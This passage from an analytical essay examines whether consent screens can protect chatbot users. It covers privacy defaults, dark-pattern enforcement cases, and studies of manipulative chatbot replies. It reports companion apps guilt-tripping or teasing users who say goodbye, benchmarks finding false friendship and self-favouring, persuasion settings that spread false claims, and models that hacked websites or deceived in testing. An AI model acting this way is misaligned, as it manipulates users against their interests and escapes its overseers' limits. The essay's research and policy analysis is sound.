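The comparison with overdrafts is imperfect. Apple's prompt makes people choose, while a pure default lets them do nothing. Overdraft coverage also has an obvious benefit when people need it, whereas most people would not notice any benefit from tracking. And Apple is not neutral, because it sells advertising itself. The French competition authority fined it €150 million in March 2025 over how it had implemented the scheme. Still, the banks could choose the words, pick the moment and ask again, while app developers had full control only over the timing. That probably explains much of the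 difference, especially as the layout of cookie banners has similarly large effects.

### What chatbots have switched on

OpenAI may train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, unless the user turns this off. The setting is in the data controls and applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations unless they opt in. According to King and colleagues, Anthropic used to train on chats with its Claude models only if users opted in, but announced in August 2025 that it was moving to opt-out. They also found that Microsoft offered a way to opt out, but that Google's and Meta's policies did not describe a clear one.

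Tom's Guide compared six chatbots in 2026 and found that some made opting out easy, some put the controls several menus deep, and some had no meaningful opt-out. It rated ChatGPT the most straightforward. The British consumer group Which? says Microsoft splits Copilot's settings between the app and the user's Microsoft account. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, calls the opt-out systems "deliberately complex". The complexity is easy to document, but it may not be deliberate, since it could also come from adding a chatbot to an account system that the company built for something else.

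ChatGPT's memory is also on by default, according to Popular Science. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a newer version that can profile the user from past conversations without being told what to remember. Turning memory off takes a moment, but removing a single fact is more work. According to OpenAI, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, then check the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps for further copies.

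There is little public data on how many people change these settings. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, 14% of participants who were shown the training opt-out said they had used it in earlier emotional conversations. Because this figure is self-reported and comes from a particular group, it can't be read as the opt-out rate for chatbot users in general. It also doesn't show that the other 86% were content with the default. In another survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive.

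The number of clicks needed to change a default can't be the whole explanation for why people keep it. A *Washington Post* guide republished by The Nightly offered to help readers fix the worst default privacy settings at five providers in 15 minutes. Not knowing what a setting does may be a bigger obstacle. In the small study *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), only two participants disabled memory, and both were unsure how that would work. A third participant, on first seeing the training setting, said they would opt out, but decided to keep sharing after reading a description of it consistent with ChatGPT's own.

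### The model's manner is a default too

A chatbot has to answer in some manner, so a user who never opens the settings gets a default one. The default sets how warmly the chatbot greets people, how freely it praises their ideas, and whether it ends each reply with a question that invites another message. Some services, including ChatGPT, let users change this by choosing a preset personality or writing instructions about tone.

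The usual causes of default effects also apply to a chatbot's default manner. Users may assume that experts chose it for good reasons. After a few months it becomes their reference point, and a plainer reply may seem cold. Effort may be less of an obstacle than in other products, because typing "be more critical" is easier than using a menu, but only users who have noticed that the chatbot's praise is excessive have a reason to type it.

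A chatbot can also talk its user out of a protective setting. Suppose memory is off and a user asks for advice about a sister they mentioned last week. The chatbot replies that it can't recall that conversation and offers to turn memory on so the user won't have to explain again. The reply is true and may well be helpful. But if the chatbot makes this offer every time the user refers to the past, it is much like the bank employee beside the cash machine, except that it is present in every conversation and can raise the matter exactly when the user would find memory useful.

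All four of Willis's conditions can hold at once here. The provider may gain from having the feature on, it has constant access to the user, the settings are confusing, and people are often unsure how much they want a chatbot to remember. A prompt like Apple's would help with some settings, because a phone's operating system could ask about access to contacts or notifications and enforce the answer. It couldn't do the same for flattery, which comes in the same text as the answer the user asked for.

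### An example with 1,000 users

Suppose a chatbot service has a feature that prolongs conversations by ending every reply with a hook, such as a hint that the chatbot has more to tell. The service has 1,000 users, including 100 heavy users, who are the most at risk. The rates below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that under opt-out, 100 people switch the feature off, and only five of them are heavy users. Suppose also that under opt-in, 100 people switch it on, and 50 of them are heavy users, because the feature appeals most to people who already talk to the chatbot a lot. If the chatbot then suggests the feature once a month to everyone who still has it off, and 10% of them agree each time, about 254 of the initial 900 (900 × 0.9¹²) will still have it off after 12 months.

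| Rule | Users exposed, of 1,000 | Heavy users exposed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 900 | 95 |
| Opt-in, and the chatbot never raises it | 100 | 50 |
| Opt-in, after 12 monthly suggestions | 746 | 86 |

Changing the default spares 800 people, a large benefit for a rule that leaves everyone's options open. The default matters for the EU's proposed off switch for addictive features, which would leave those features on for adults who do nothing. But the opt-in rule spares fewer than half of the heavy users, and a year of polite suggestions from the chatbot undoes most of the rule's benefit for everyone. Keeping the number near 100 would require another rule about what the chatbot may say.

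## What has enforcement against dark patterns achieved?

Companies can undo a protective default through the way they ask for consent, as American banks did. Regulators might be able to make consent a better safeguard by punishing designs that undermine it. They have tried this for several years with shops, games and cookie banners, and have recently begun to pursue chatbot companies, though mostly for other reasons.

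### How common dark patterns are and how well they work

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that chose products on shopping websites, added them to the cart and went to the checkout. It collected text from about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 sites. Software then grouped similar wording, and the researchers inspected the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites studied, and popular sites were more likely to have them. The true share must be higher, because the program collected only text and missed tricks that rely on colour or layout.

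The researchers found deceptive practices on 183 sites, such as a "limited-time" discount that starts again when the visitor refreshes the page. They also identified 22 outside companies that supply websites with ready-made dark patterns, and two of the companies openly advertised deceptive messages. A regulator with a small staff might get further by pursuing these 22 suppliers than by pursuing more than a thousand shops.

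Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested whether dark patterns work, which a count of them doesn't show. They told a large sample of Americans they could have an identity theft protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee, and varied how hard it was to refuse.

| Version | What a person had to do to refuse | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Click "decline" | 11.3% |
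| Mild | Pass over a recommended "accept" option, then confirm the refusal on further screens | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The same, then wait through timed screens about identity theft and answer a confusing question | 41.9% |

If about 11.3% of people wanted the plan, the design produced more than half of the acceptances in the mild version and almost three-quarters in the aggressive one. A real company could have cited every one of those acceptances as proof of consent. Tripling the monthly fee made no significant difference to the acceptance rate.

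The aggressive version of the design annoyed people, but the mild version provoked hardly any backlash, and people with less education were especially susceptible to it. Regulators find many of their cases through complaints, but a mildly manipulative design can more than double sales without making many customers angry enough to complain.

### Fortnite and Amazon Prime

In December 2022 the FTC announced two settlements with Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite. Epic agreed to pay a $275 million penalty over children's privacy and $245 million in refunds over dark patterns and billing. The FTC said Fortnite's buttons were so confusing and inconsistent that players could incur a charge with a single press, and that children could buy things without a parent's consent. It also said Epic hid the button for undoing a purchase under the settings tab and locked the accounts of customers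 who disputed charges with their card company.

Much of the proof against Epic came from inside the company. In its complaint, the FTC described over a million reports from players about unwanted charges, warnings from employees, and internal tests that Epic used to make its cancel and refund features harder to find. The final order forbids Epic from using dark patterns to charge people. The privacy settlement went further and required Epic to keep voice and text chat off by default for children and teenagers.

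The Amazon case was about Prime, a $14.99-a-month subscription that includes free shipping. Customers who wanted to buy something without joining had to find and click options such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Some buttons that completed a purchase did not make clear that they also started a subscription. To cancel, members had to go through several pages, a process Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic poem about a long war.

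Amazon's internal documents frequently mentioned "accidental" sign-ups, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The FTC alleged that employees had asked for a fix and that executives avoided one because it would have hurt revenue. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them the subscription terms. Amazon settled in September 2025, on the second day of a jury trial expected to last 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion to customers, and to simplify cancellation.

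The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 and settled a little over two years later. Consumer groups, including the privacy group EPIC, had described Amazon's subscription practices more than four years before the settlement, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). The settlement equals about 19 days of Amazon's subscription revenue, which was more than $12 billion in a single quarter of 2025.

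### The "click to cancel" rule

An order against Amazon binds only Amazon. In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general "click to cancel" rule that would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before its main provisions were due to take effect.

The judges objected to how the FTC made the rule and did not decide whether it was a good rule. American law requires the FTC to publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. The agency had skipped the analysis because it first expected a smaller effect.

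The FTC then started again, asking for comments in December 2025 on a petition for a new rule and beginning work on one in early 2026. The first attempt took five years from initial notice to final text, so a replacement could take years too. The agency can still use the law it used against Amazon, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. The Amazon settlement came 11 weeks after the court's decision, so losing the rule did not stop enforcement, but without it the FTC has to prove its case against one company at a time.

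### French fines and the Digital Services Act

At the end of 2021, the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Officials could establish this by visiting the websites and counting clicks. They didn't have to show that anyone was misled or prove the companies' intent. The fines came nine months after a grace period for websites ended. The companies had three months to make refusing as simple as accepting, or pay €100,000 for each further day.

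The CNIL later fined Microsoft and TikTok over similar banners. In September 2025 it fined Google another €325 million, partly over cookies, and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million. Shein had placed advertising cookies on people's devices as soon as they visited its site, before they could respond to the consent banner, so a better-designed banner would not have protected them from those cookies.

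Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, it does not cover practices already regulated by the GDPR or the EU's main consumer directive, so it excludes most requests for consent to data use. It also applies only to platforms that spread their users' content to the public, so it may not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

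The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening its case. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act. X's blue checkmark had once shown that X had verified a user's identity, but X then let anyone buy one. The Commission concluded that this deceived users and exposed them to impersonation scams, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). The checkmark accounted for €45 million of the fine, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest was for an inadequate advertising archive and for obstructing researchers.

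The decision establishes that a misleading symbol can break the law even without a false statement. But the checkmark misled people about who was behind an account, and X did not use it to ask for consent, so the case only partly shows how Article 25 would apply to a manipulative request.

Other proceedings under the Act deal more directly with designs that keep people using a service. Under the Act, the biggest platforms have to assess what harm their own services could do and set out measures against it. In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram that focus on infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, according to Sarah K's article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). Euronews reported in *EU tells TikTok to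 change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) that the EU told TikTok in November to change its feed.

Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can still answer. They are relevant here because the product shows users the next video without asking them to agree to it. The Commission is objecting to what the product does to people, and better consent screens could not resolve that objection.

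### Did the designs improve?

The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from individual companies. Epic made the purchase process clearer and slower in Fortnite and two other games, according to MCV's *The FTC has ordered Epic Games to pay $245 million to consumers*. Google added a "Reject all" button to its European cookie banners in April 2022, a few months after the French fine. That is probably a substantial improvement, given how much such a button mattered in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues.

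Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC may have changed little about how customers sign up and cancel. The company said the settlement's requirements largely matched the process it had used for several years, California Insider reports. According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon had changed its "Iliad" cancellation process in April 2023, under pressure from the agency and two months before the lawsuit. The investigation may therefore have improved cancellation well before the settlement. But the order adds an independent monitor, who should make it harder for Amazon to change the process back.

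The threat of a complaint can also have some effect. In 2021 the campaign group noyb sent draft complaints about cookie banners to more than 500 companies. By its own count, they fixed 42% of the violations within a month, but 82% of the companies still hadn't fully complied. Partial compliance makes sense for a company that wants to look cooperative while keeping its consent rate high.

Dark patterns remained common across the market. In early 2024, a network of consumer protection agencies examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, and found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76% of them. That figure can't be compared directly with the 11% that Mathur and colleagues found in their 2019 crawl, since the agencies looked at subscription sellers and checked them by hand. A good test of enforcement would repeat the crawl on the same shops and compare those that had faced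 a regulator with similar ones that hadn't. It is reasonable to believe that enforcement fixes particular screens, but without such a test there is little basis for saying that it has made dark patterns rarer.

### What regulators accuse chatbot companies of

In an early action against a companion chatbot, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company behind Replika in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for processing data without a valid legal basis, having an inadequate privacy policy and lacking effective age checks. The company could fix all of these violations without changing how the chatbot talks to lonely adults.

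In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry that dealt more directly with chatbot conversations. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and what they do with the information people share in conversations. These are the right questions for investigating manipulation, but the FTC was using its power to study an industry and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Its earlier study of social media companies took almost four years from the orders to the report.

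The FTC's subpoenas of October 2026 to Anthropic and OpenAI are part of a different investigation. They followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Its power over unfair and deceptive practices is wide enough to cover manipulation, but none of the requests reported so far are about that.

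American states have made the most direct accusations. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of pretending to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, and that teenagers use it for an average of less than 15 minutes a day.

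Eight states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. That is fairly close to an accusation of manipulation. But the cases may depend on the narrower question of whether OpenAI told the truth when it called its product safe, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). New Mexico won $942 million from Meta with the same approach. California's lawsuit of November 2026 also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

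A company can answer an accusation of deception by promising less. If OpenAI warned everyone that ChatGPT may flatter them and reinforce false beliefs, much of the case about its safety claims would disappear, and the chatbot could go on doing both. Enforcement against deception would then produce a better notice, but the states are also asking the courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works. OpenAI will probably reply that the chatbot's answers are protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis.

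Lawsuits can also target the design itself. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms, Newsroom America notes, and Meta later agreed to stronger protections for children in a settlement worth up to $18 billion. A negligent design claim does not depend on what the company told its users, so a more honest notice would be less of a defence.

Companies sometimes change a chatbot before a court orders them to, but the changes may not last. Character.AI restricted what minors could do on its service, and its owner then went bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The buyer might also acquire years of private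 conversations about users' mental health and relationships.

### What a conversation lacks as evidence

The successful cases had good evidence that chatbots may not provide. Investigators could show a judge the screen that customers saw. Everyone who visited Google's French website in 2021 saw much the same banner, and anyone could count the clicks. Chatbot users don't share a screen like this, because replies vary by user and the model may change.

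Chat logs make up for some of this because they record every word. An investigator can also send a chatbot thousands of test messages and count the manipulative replies, as researchers have begun to do. But it is hard to decide which replies are manipulative. One click to accept and five to refuse is clearly unequal, but "I'll miss our talks" could be a pleasantry or a guilt trip, depending on who receives it and what they have said before.

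Regulators also had the companies' own documents and tests. Chatbot developers probably have similar material, since they can test two versions of a model on users and see which one people return to more often. Regulators could subpoena those results, but the results would be more ambiguous than Amazon's. Almost no one wants to be signed up for Prime without realizing it, whereas people may talk longer to a chatbot because it has become more useful. Investigators would need to find a version that kept users longer without helping them more, and ideally evidence that an employee had pointed this out.

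Finally, the customers of Epic and Amazon had lost money. A regulator can use the charges on a bank statement to prove that something happened, measure the harm and calculate the refund. Someone whose chatbot has agreed with them for six months may have lost a friendship or made a bad decision, but there is no similar record of the harm, and they may be fond of the chatbot and not want to complain. Luguri and Strahilevitz could also compare their participants with a control group that saw an honest screen, but there is no such comparison for one person's changed opinions.

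The easiest chatbot case to prove would therefore be one that resembles earlier dark-pattern cases. If a companion chatbot pleads with a user who is trying to cancel a paid plan, and the user stays, the evidence includes the company's log of the plea and the user's monthly bills.

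## What can a chatbot do that a consent screen cannot cover?

When a companion chatbot pleads with a customer who is cancelling, the customer's agreement at sign-up doesn't cover the plea. That agreement fails the fourth condition for protective consent, that the person agrees to something fixed. A company can fix a subscription price for a year and list the data it collects in a privacy policy. But how a chatbot treats its user depends on several things that change after the user clicks "I agree", and the user can see only some of them.

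### How a reply comes about

A language model writes a reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next word is, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. In outline:

probability of the next word = f(model, operator's instructions, stored memories, conversation so far)

- The model comes out of training. Post-training in particular shapes how warm, deferential or insistent it tends to be, and the developer can install a new version under the same product name.
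- The operator, meaning the company that runs the service, places a text in front of every conversation that tells the model how to behave. Developers call this text the system prompt. Users normally can't see it, and the operator can rewrite it at any time.
- The memories are whatever the service has kept from earlier conversations.
- The conversation so far includes everything the user has revealed this evening.

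At sign-up, the user can't inspect the model's training or the system prompt, and the memories and conversation that will also shape its replies don't exist yet. Even someone who knew all four couldn't predict a reply exactly, because of the randomness in how the model generates it.

Suppose an operator adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to give users a reason to stay. By the next day, the chatbot's behavior has changed slightly for all users, but the app and its terms look the same, and the company has not asked anyone to consent to the change.

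*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists much the same influences on what a user reads. The report, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, notes that developers can tune a model to encourage longer conversations or steer people towards particular products. It also acknowledges that a manipulative reply may come from the model's statistics without anybody intending it, and that attempts to train such behaviour away don't always succeed.

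The terms of service may not identify the model. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from Trinity College Dublin, reviews the terms of five companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. None disclosed which language models the app used, or how many. Replika's terms said in 2023 that the company hosted and trained its own models, but by March 2026 they referred to third-party models and providers. Someone who signed up in 2023 may now be confiding in another company's model.

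Asking for consent again whenever something important changes, as the FTC staff wanted companies to do before putting old data to a new use, would add to consent fatigue because developers revise their models often. The requests would also be very hard to answer, because users can't tell from "we have updated our model" how the new model will treat them, whereas they can weigh a specific change such as "we will now share your address with advertisers".

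### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a Harvard study of how companion apps respond.

The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two coders independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The researchers excluded the few replies on which the coders disagreed.

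On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps is 37%, or 31% if we include the sixth, Flourish, a mental health and wellness app that produced no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In 13%, the chatbot wrote as if it could physically hold the user back or refuse permission to go.

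The differences between apps are probably the most useful part of this audit. An app can evidently let people leave without pleading with them to stay, so the pleading is not an unavoidable by-product of language models. But a privacy policy describes what happens to data, so someone comparing the policies of PolyBuzz and Flourish would have no particular reason to expect the apps to respond so differently when a user says goodbye.

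To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own companion chatbot and had 1,161 people talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
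| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, but neither guilt nor reported enjoyment explained the extra time or messages. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages under every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which fits with users sending a quick retort. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept typing. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many users were simply being polite to the chatbot.

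In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The arm-grabbing and the plea made them much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint did neither, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. So the tactic that kept people chatting longest provoked the least backlash. Luguri and Strahilevitz similarly found that mild dark patterns sold subscriptions without provoking one. Fear of losing customers may therefore keep companies from using pleas and arm-grabbing, but it is unlikely to keep them from using hints.

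The extra time was short, averaging about 80 seconds at most, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to a chatbot they had just started using. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't seem to require much of a relationship. It remains unknown whether a plea works better on someone who has used a companion for a year. De Freitas also reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less drawn in by curiosity, so recognising a tactic offers some defence.

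For consent, the timing matters more than the number of seconds. A user who says goodbye is saying about as clearly as they can that they no longer want the conversation, but the GDPR's rule that consent must be easy to withdraw doesn't help them, because it covers only personal data.

### What a complete notice would have to list

A company could try to describe such conduct in its terms. Joshi and colleagues give an idea of how long the description would be. They reviewed earlier classifications of dark patterns in websites, games and other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and arrived at 37, in five groups:

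- exploiting data and memory
- giving misleading information
- reducing the user's autonomy to keep them engaged
- simulating a social or emotional bond
- pressing people to spend money

The report's examples include a chatbot that ends a reply by teasing something it could reveal next, and an app that rewards users for logging in every day. The list shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Some entries are only warnings. For example, the report has no evidence that companies time advertisements to moments of emotional vulnerability, and it identifies no chatbot that has demanded payment to preserve a user's memories. The list also includes behavior that most people would presumably find helpful. When ChatGPT and Claude answered a question about furniture by asking for the dimensions of the room, the report counted this as a pattern that draws out personal information.

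This breadth is a problem for any notice. A notice about one specific behaviour would miss most of the others, and one covering all 37 would need wording like "the chatbot may try to influence you". That is true but gives nobody a basis for a decision, and it is hardly more precise than "improving user experience", which the EDPB rejects.

Joshi and colleagues also argue that dark patterns don't depend on the user being unaware. People return favours, respond to warmth and treat things that talk as social beings, even when they know they are talking to software. The participants who were polite to a chatbot they were trying to leave illustrate this.

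The chatbot can also contradict the notice. When the researchers told Meta AI they wanted to share a secret, it promised not to tell a soul, although company staff may be able to read chat logs. The researchers set up this single exchange, and another user might get a more careful answer. But a reassuring sentence in the middle of a conversation is likely to influence a user more than a paragraph in a policy they skipped months earlier.

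### Five companion apps under observation

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) looked for dark patterns in the same five apps whose terms the AI Accountability Lab reviewed. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script through each app, from creating an account to paying for a subscription and cancelling it. After a joint first round, two researchers annotated each app's recordings separately and then compared their notes.

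The annotators found 276 dark patterns. In 87 cases the app hid, delayed or distorted information, and in 100 it skewed the choices, most often by making one option more prominent than another, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a small "X". The remaining 89 didn't fit the existing categories. They included levels that measure a user's "relationship" with a character and unlock more intimacy as it rises. The annotators disagreed about 23 cases, often over whether a common sales technique was bad enough to count as a dark pattern.

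The total depends on how many screens the script visited and how finely the researchers divided them, so it can't be used as a rate. Many of the patterns, such as the lopsided buttons, are also the visible kind that regulators already punish on cookie banners.

Generated text is harder to cover with a consent screen. The researchers recorded 171 cases of an app presenting its character as human-like, such as by giving it feelings or a day job, at least 84 of them in messages the model wrote. Characters professed a bond with the user almost from the start. When the researchers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, most characters expressed sadness or asked for a justification. Nomi's reply included "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

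As Rauh and colleagues acknowledge, those were single replies, and a second attempt might have gone differently. The same caution applies to anyone trying to find out what they are consenting to, because a customer who tries an app for an evening sees only a handful of the unlimited number of replies it could give.

### Can tests reveal how a chatbot will behave?

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, could in principle give buyers information that a notice can't. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt, put 660 prompts to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The prompts were designed to draw out six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, fostering a false sense of friendship, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising it.

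On average, the models showed the behaviour in 48% of conversations, with rates from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The "user retention" category, which covers false friendship, averaged 77%. Models from the same developer tended to have similar rates, which suggests that the developer's choices affect how often the behaviour occurs.

The benchmark's prompts are designed to provoke dark patterns, so an ordinary user would meet them less often than in every second conversation. It also counts harmful output, such as advice on committing a crime, which is dangerous but doesn't steer the user for the provider's benefit. Leaving that category out barely changes the average, which becomes 47%. Three language models judged the replies, and one of them, Gemini, rated models from its own family more leniently in the category for favouring the developer's products.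 Human experts reviewed the judgements.

All 14 models are now old. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to nearly 40 models, with prompts in Chinese and English, and added measures for models that display their reasoning before they answer. It found significant risks of manipulation in the displayed reasoning, which users may take as an honest account of how the model reached its answer.

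Even an up-to-date score stays accurate for only a limited time, and it may not describe the product people use. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots, so their results leave out one of the four inputs to a reply. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that a model's scores through an API, the channel programmers use to reach it directly, were an unreliable guide to its scores in the chat window. The benchmarks covered skills such as arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. A chatbot's manner probably depends on its system prompt at least as much as its arithmetic does, so there is little reason to expect scores for manipulation to transfer better.

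### Who controls how persuasive a chatbot is

How much the hidden inputs matter depends on how much they affect people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of several of them separately. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

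The researchers varied the model's size, its post-training, its instructions and what it knew about the person. One form of post-training used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. The table gives changes in percentage points.

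| Lever | Change in persuasion | Accuracy of the chatbot's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate |
| Reward model, on open-source models | +2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | 62% accurate, against 78% with other instructions (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher in larger models with the same post-training |
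| Information about the person | +0.4 | Not separately reported |

Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions up to 27%. The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less when they already had extensive post-training.

The comparison of the two GPT-4o versions is directly relevant to the fourth condition. The versions had the same name and, as far as outsiders can tell, the same size. Over seven months, developer changes that no user chose made the model considerably more persuasive and less accurate. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI intended either result.

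The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence. If 62% were accurate, nine or ten were not. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which is too short for anyone to check 25 claims. But false claims did not seem to be what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

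That complicates any charge of manipulation, because giving someone relevant facts is how honest persuasion works, and 81% of the claims across the study were rated accurate. But the setting that persuaded best also produced more falsehoods, and users could not tell that someone had turned it up. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

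Information about the person was the weakest lever, never adding more than one point. This offers some reassurance about messages tailored to people's psychology, but less about notice and consent, because privacy notices cover personal data. A user who refused every use of their data would have removed that lever's 0.4-point effect and left the others where the company had set them. The result may not hold for companion chatbots, which can draw on a year of personal conversations. The models in the study had only people's initial opinions, their reasons and, in some versions, basic demographic details.

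The study also has a limit that favours the defenders of consent, because people may not choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot outside an experiment. But among those who did so in the study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The models have also improved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

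### People agree to therapy without a script

Consent to a conversation can't require knowing the exact words in advance, because then no one could give it. A client who starts therapy doesn't know what the therapist will say in the third session, and nobody thinks this makes their consent worthless. People also hire coaches, take lessons and subscribe to newspapers without knowing exactly what they will hear or read.

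This objection is correct but limited, and the fourth condition has to allow for it. The kind of conduct a person can expect and whose interests it serves must stay fixed. A therapy client agrees to treatment by a particular person for the client's own benefit. That consent can be open-ended because professional duties of loyalty hold the therapist to those terms, whatever the client has signed.

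A therapist who charges by the hour gains from another session, just as a chatbot company can. But the client gets to know one therapist, and what they learn in the first month still helps them judge that therapist in the tenth. A chatbot's developer can replace the model overnight, so what a user has learned about it may no longer apply. A chatbot can also run on confidential instructions that a company with a stake in longer sessions can rewrite between conversations, while a therapist normally doesn't work under such instructions.

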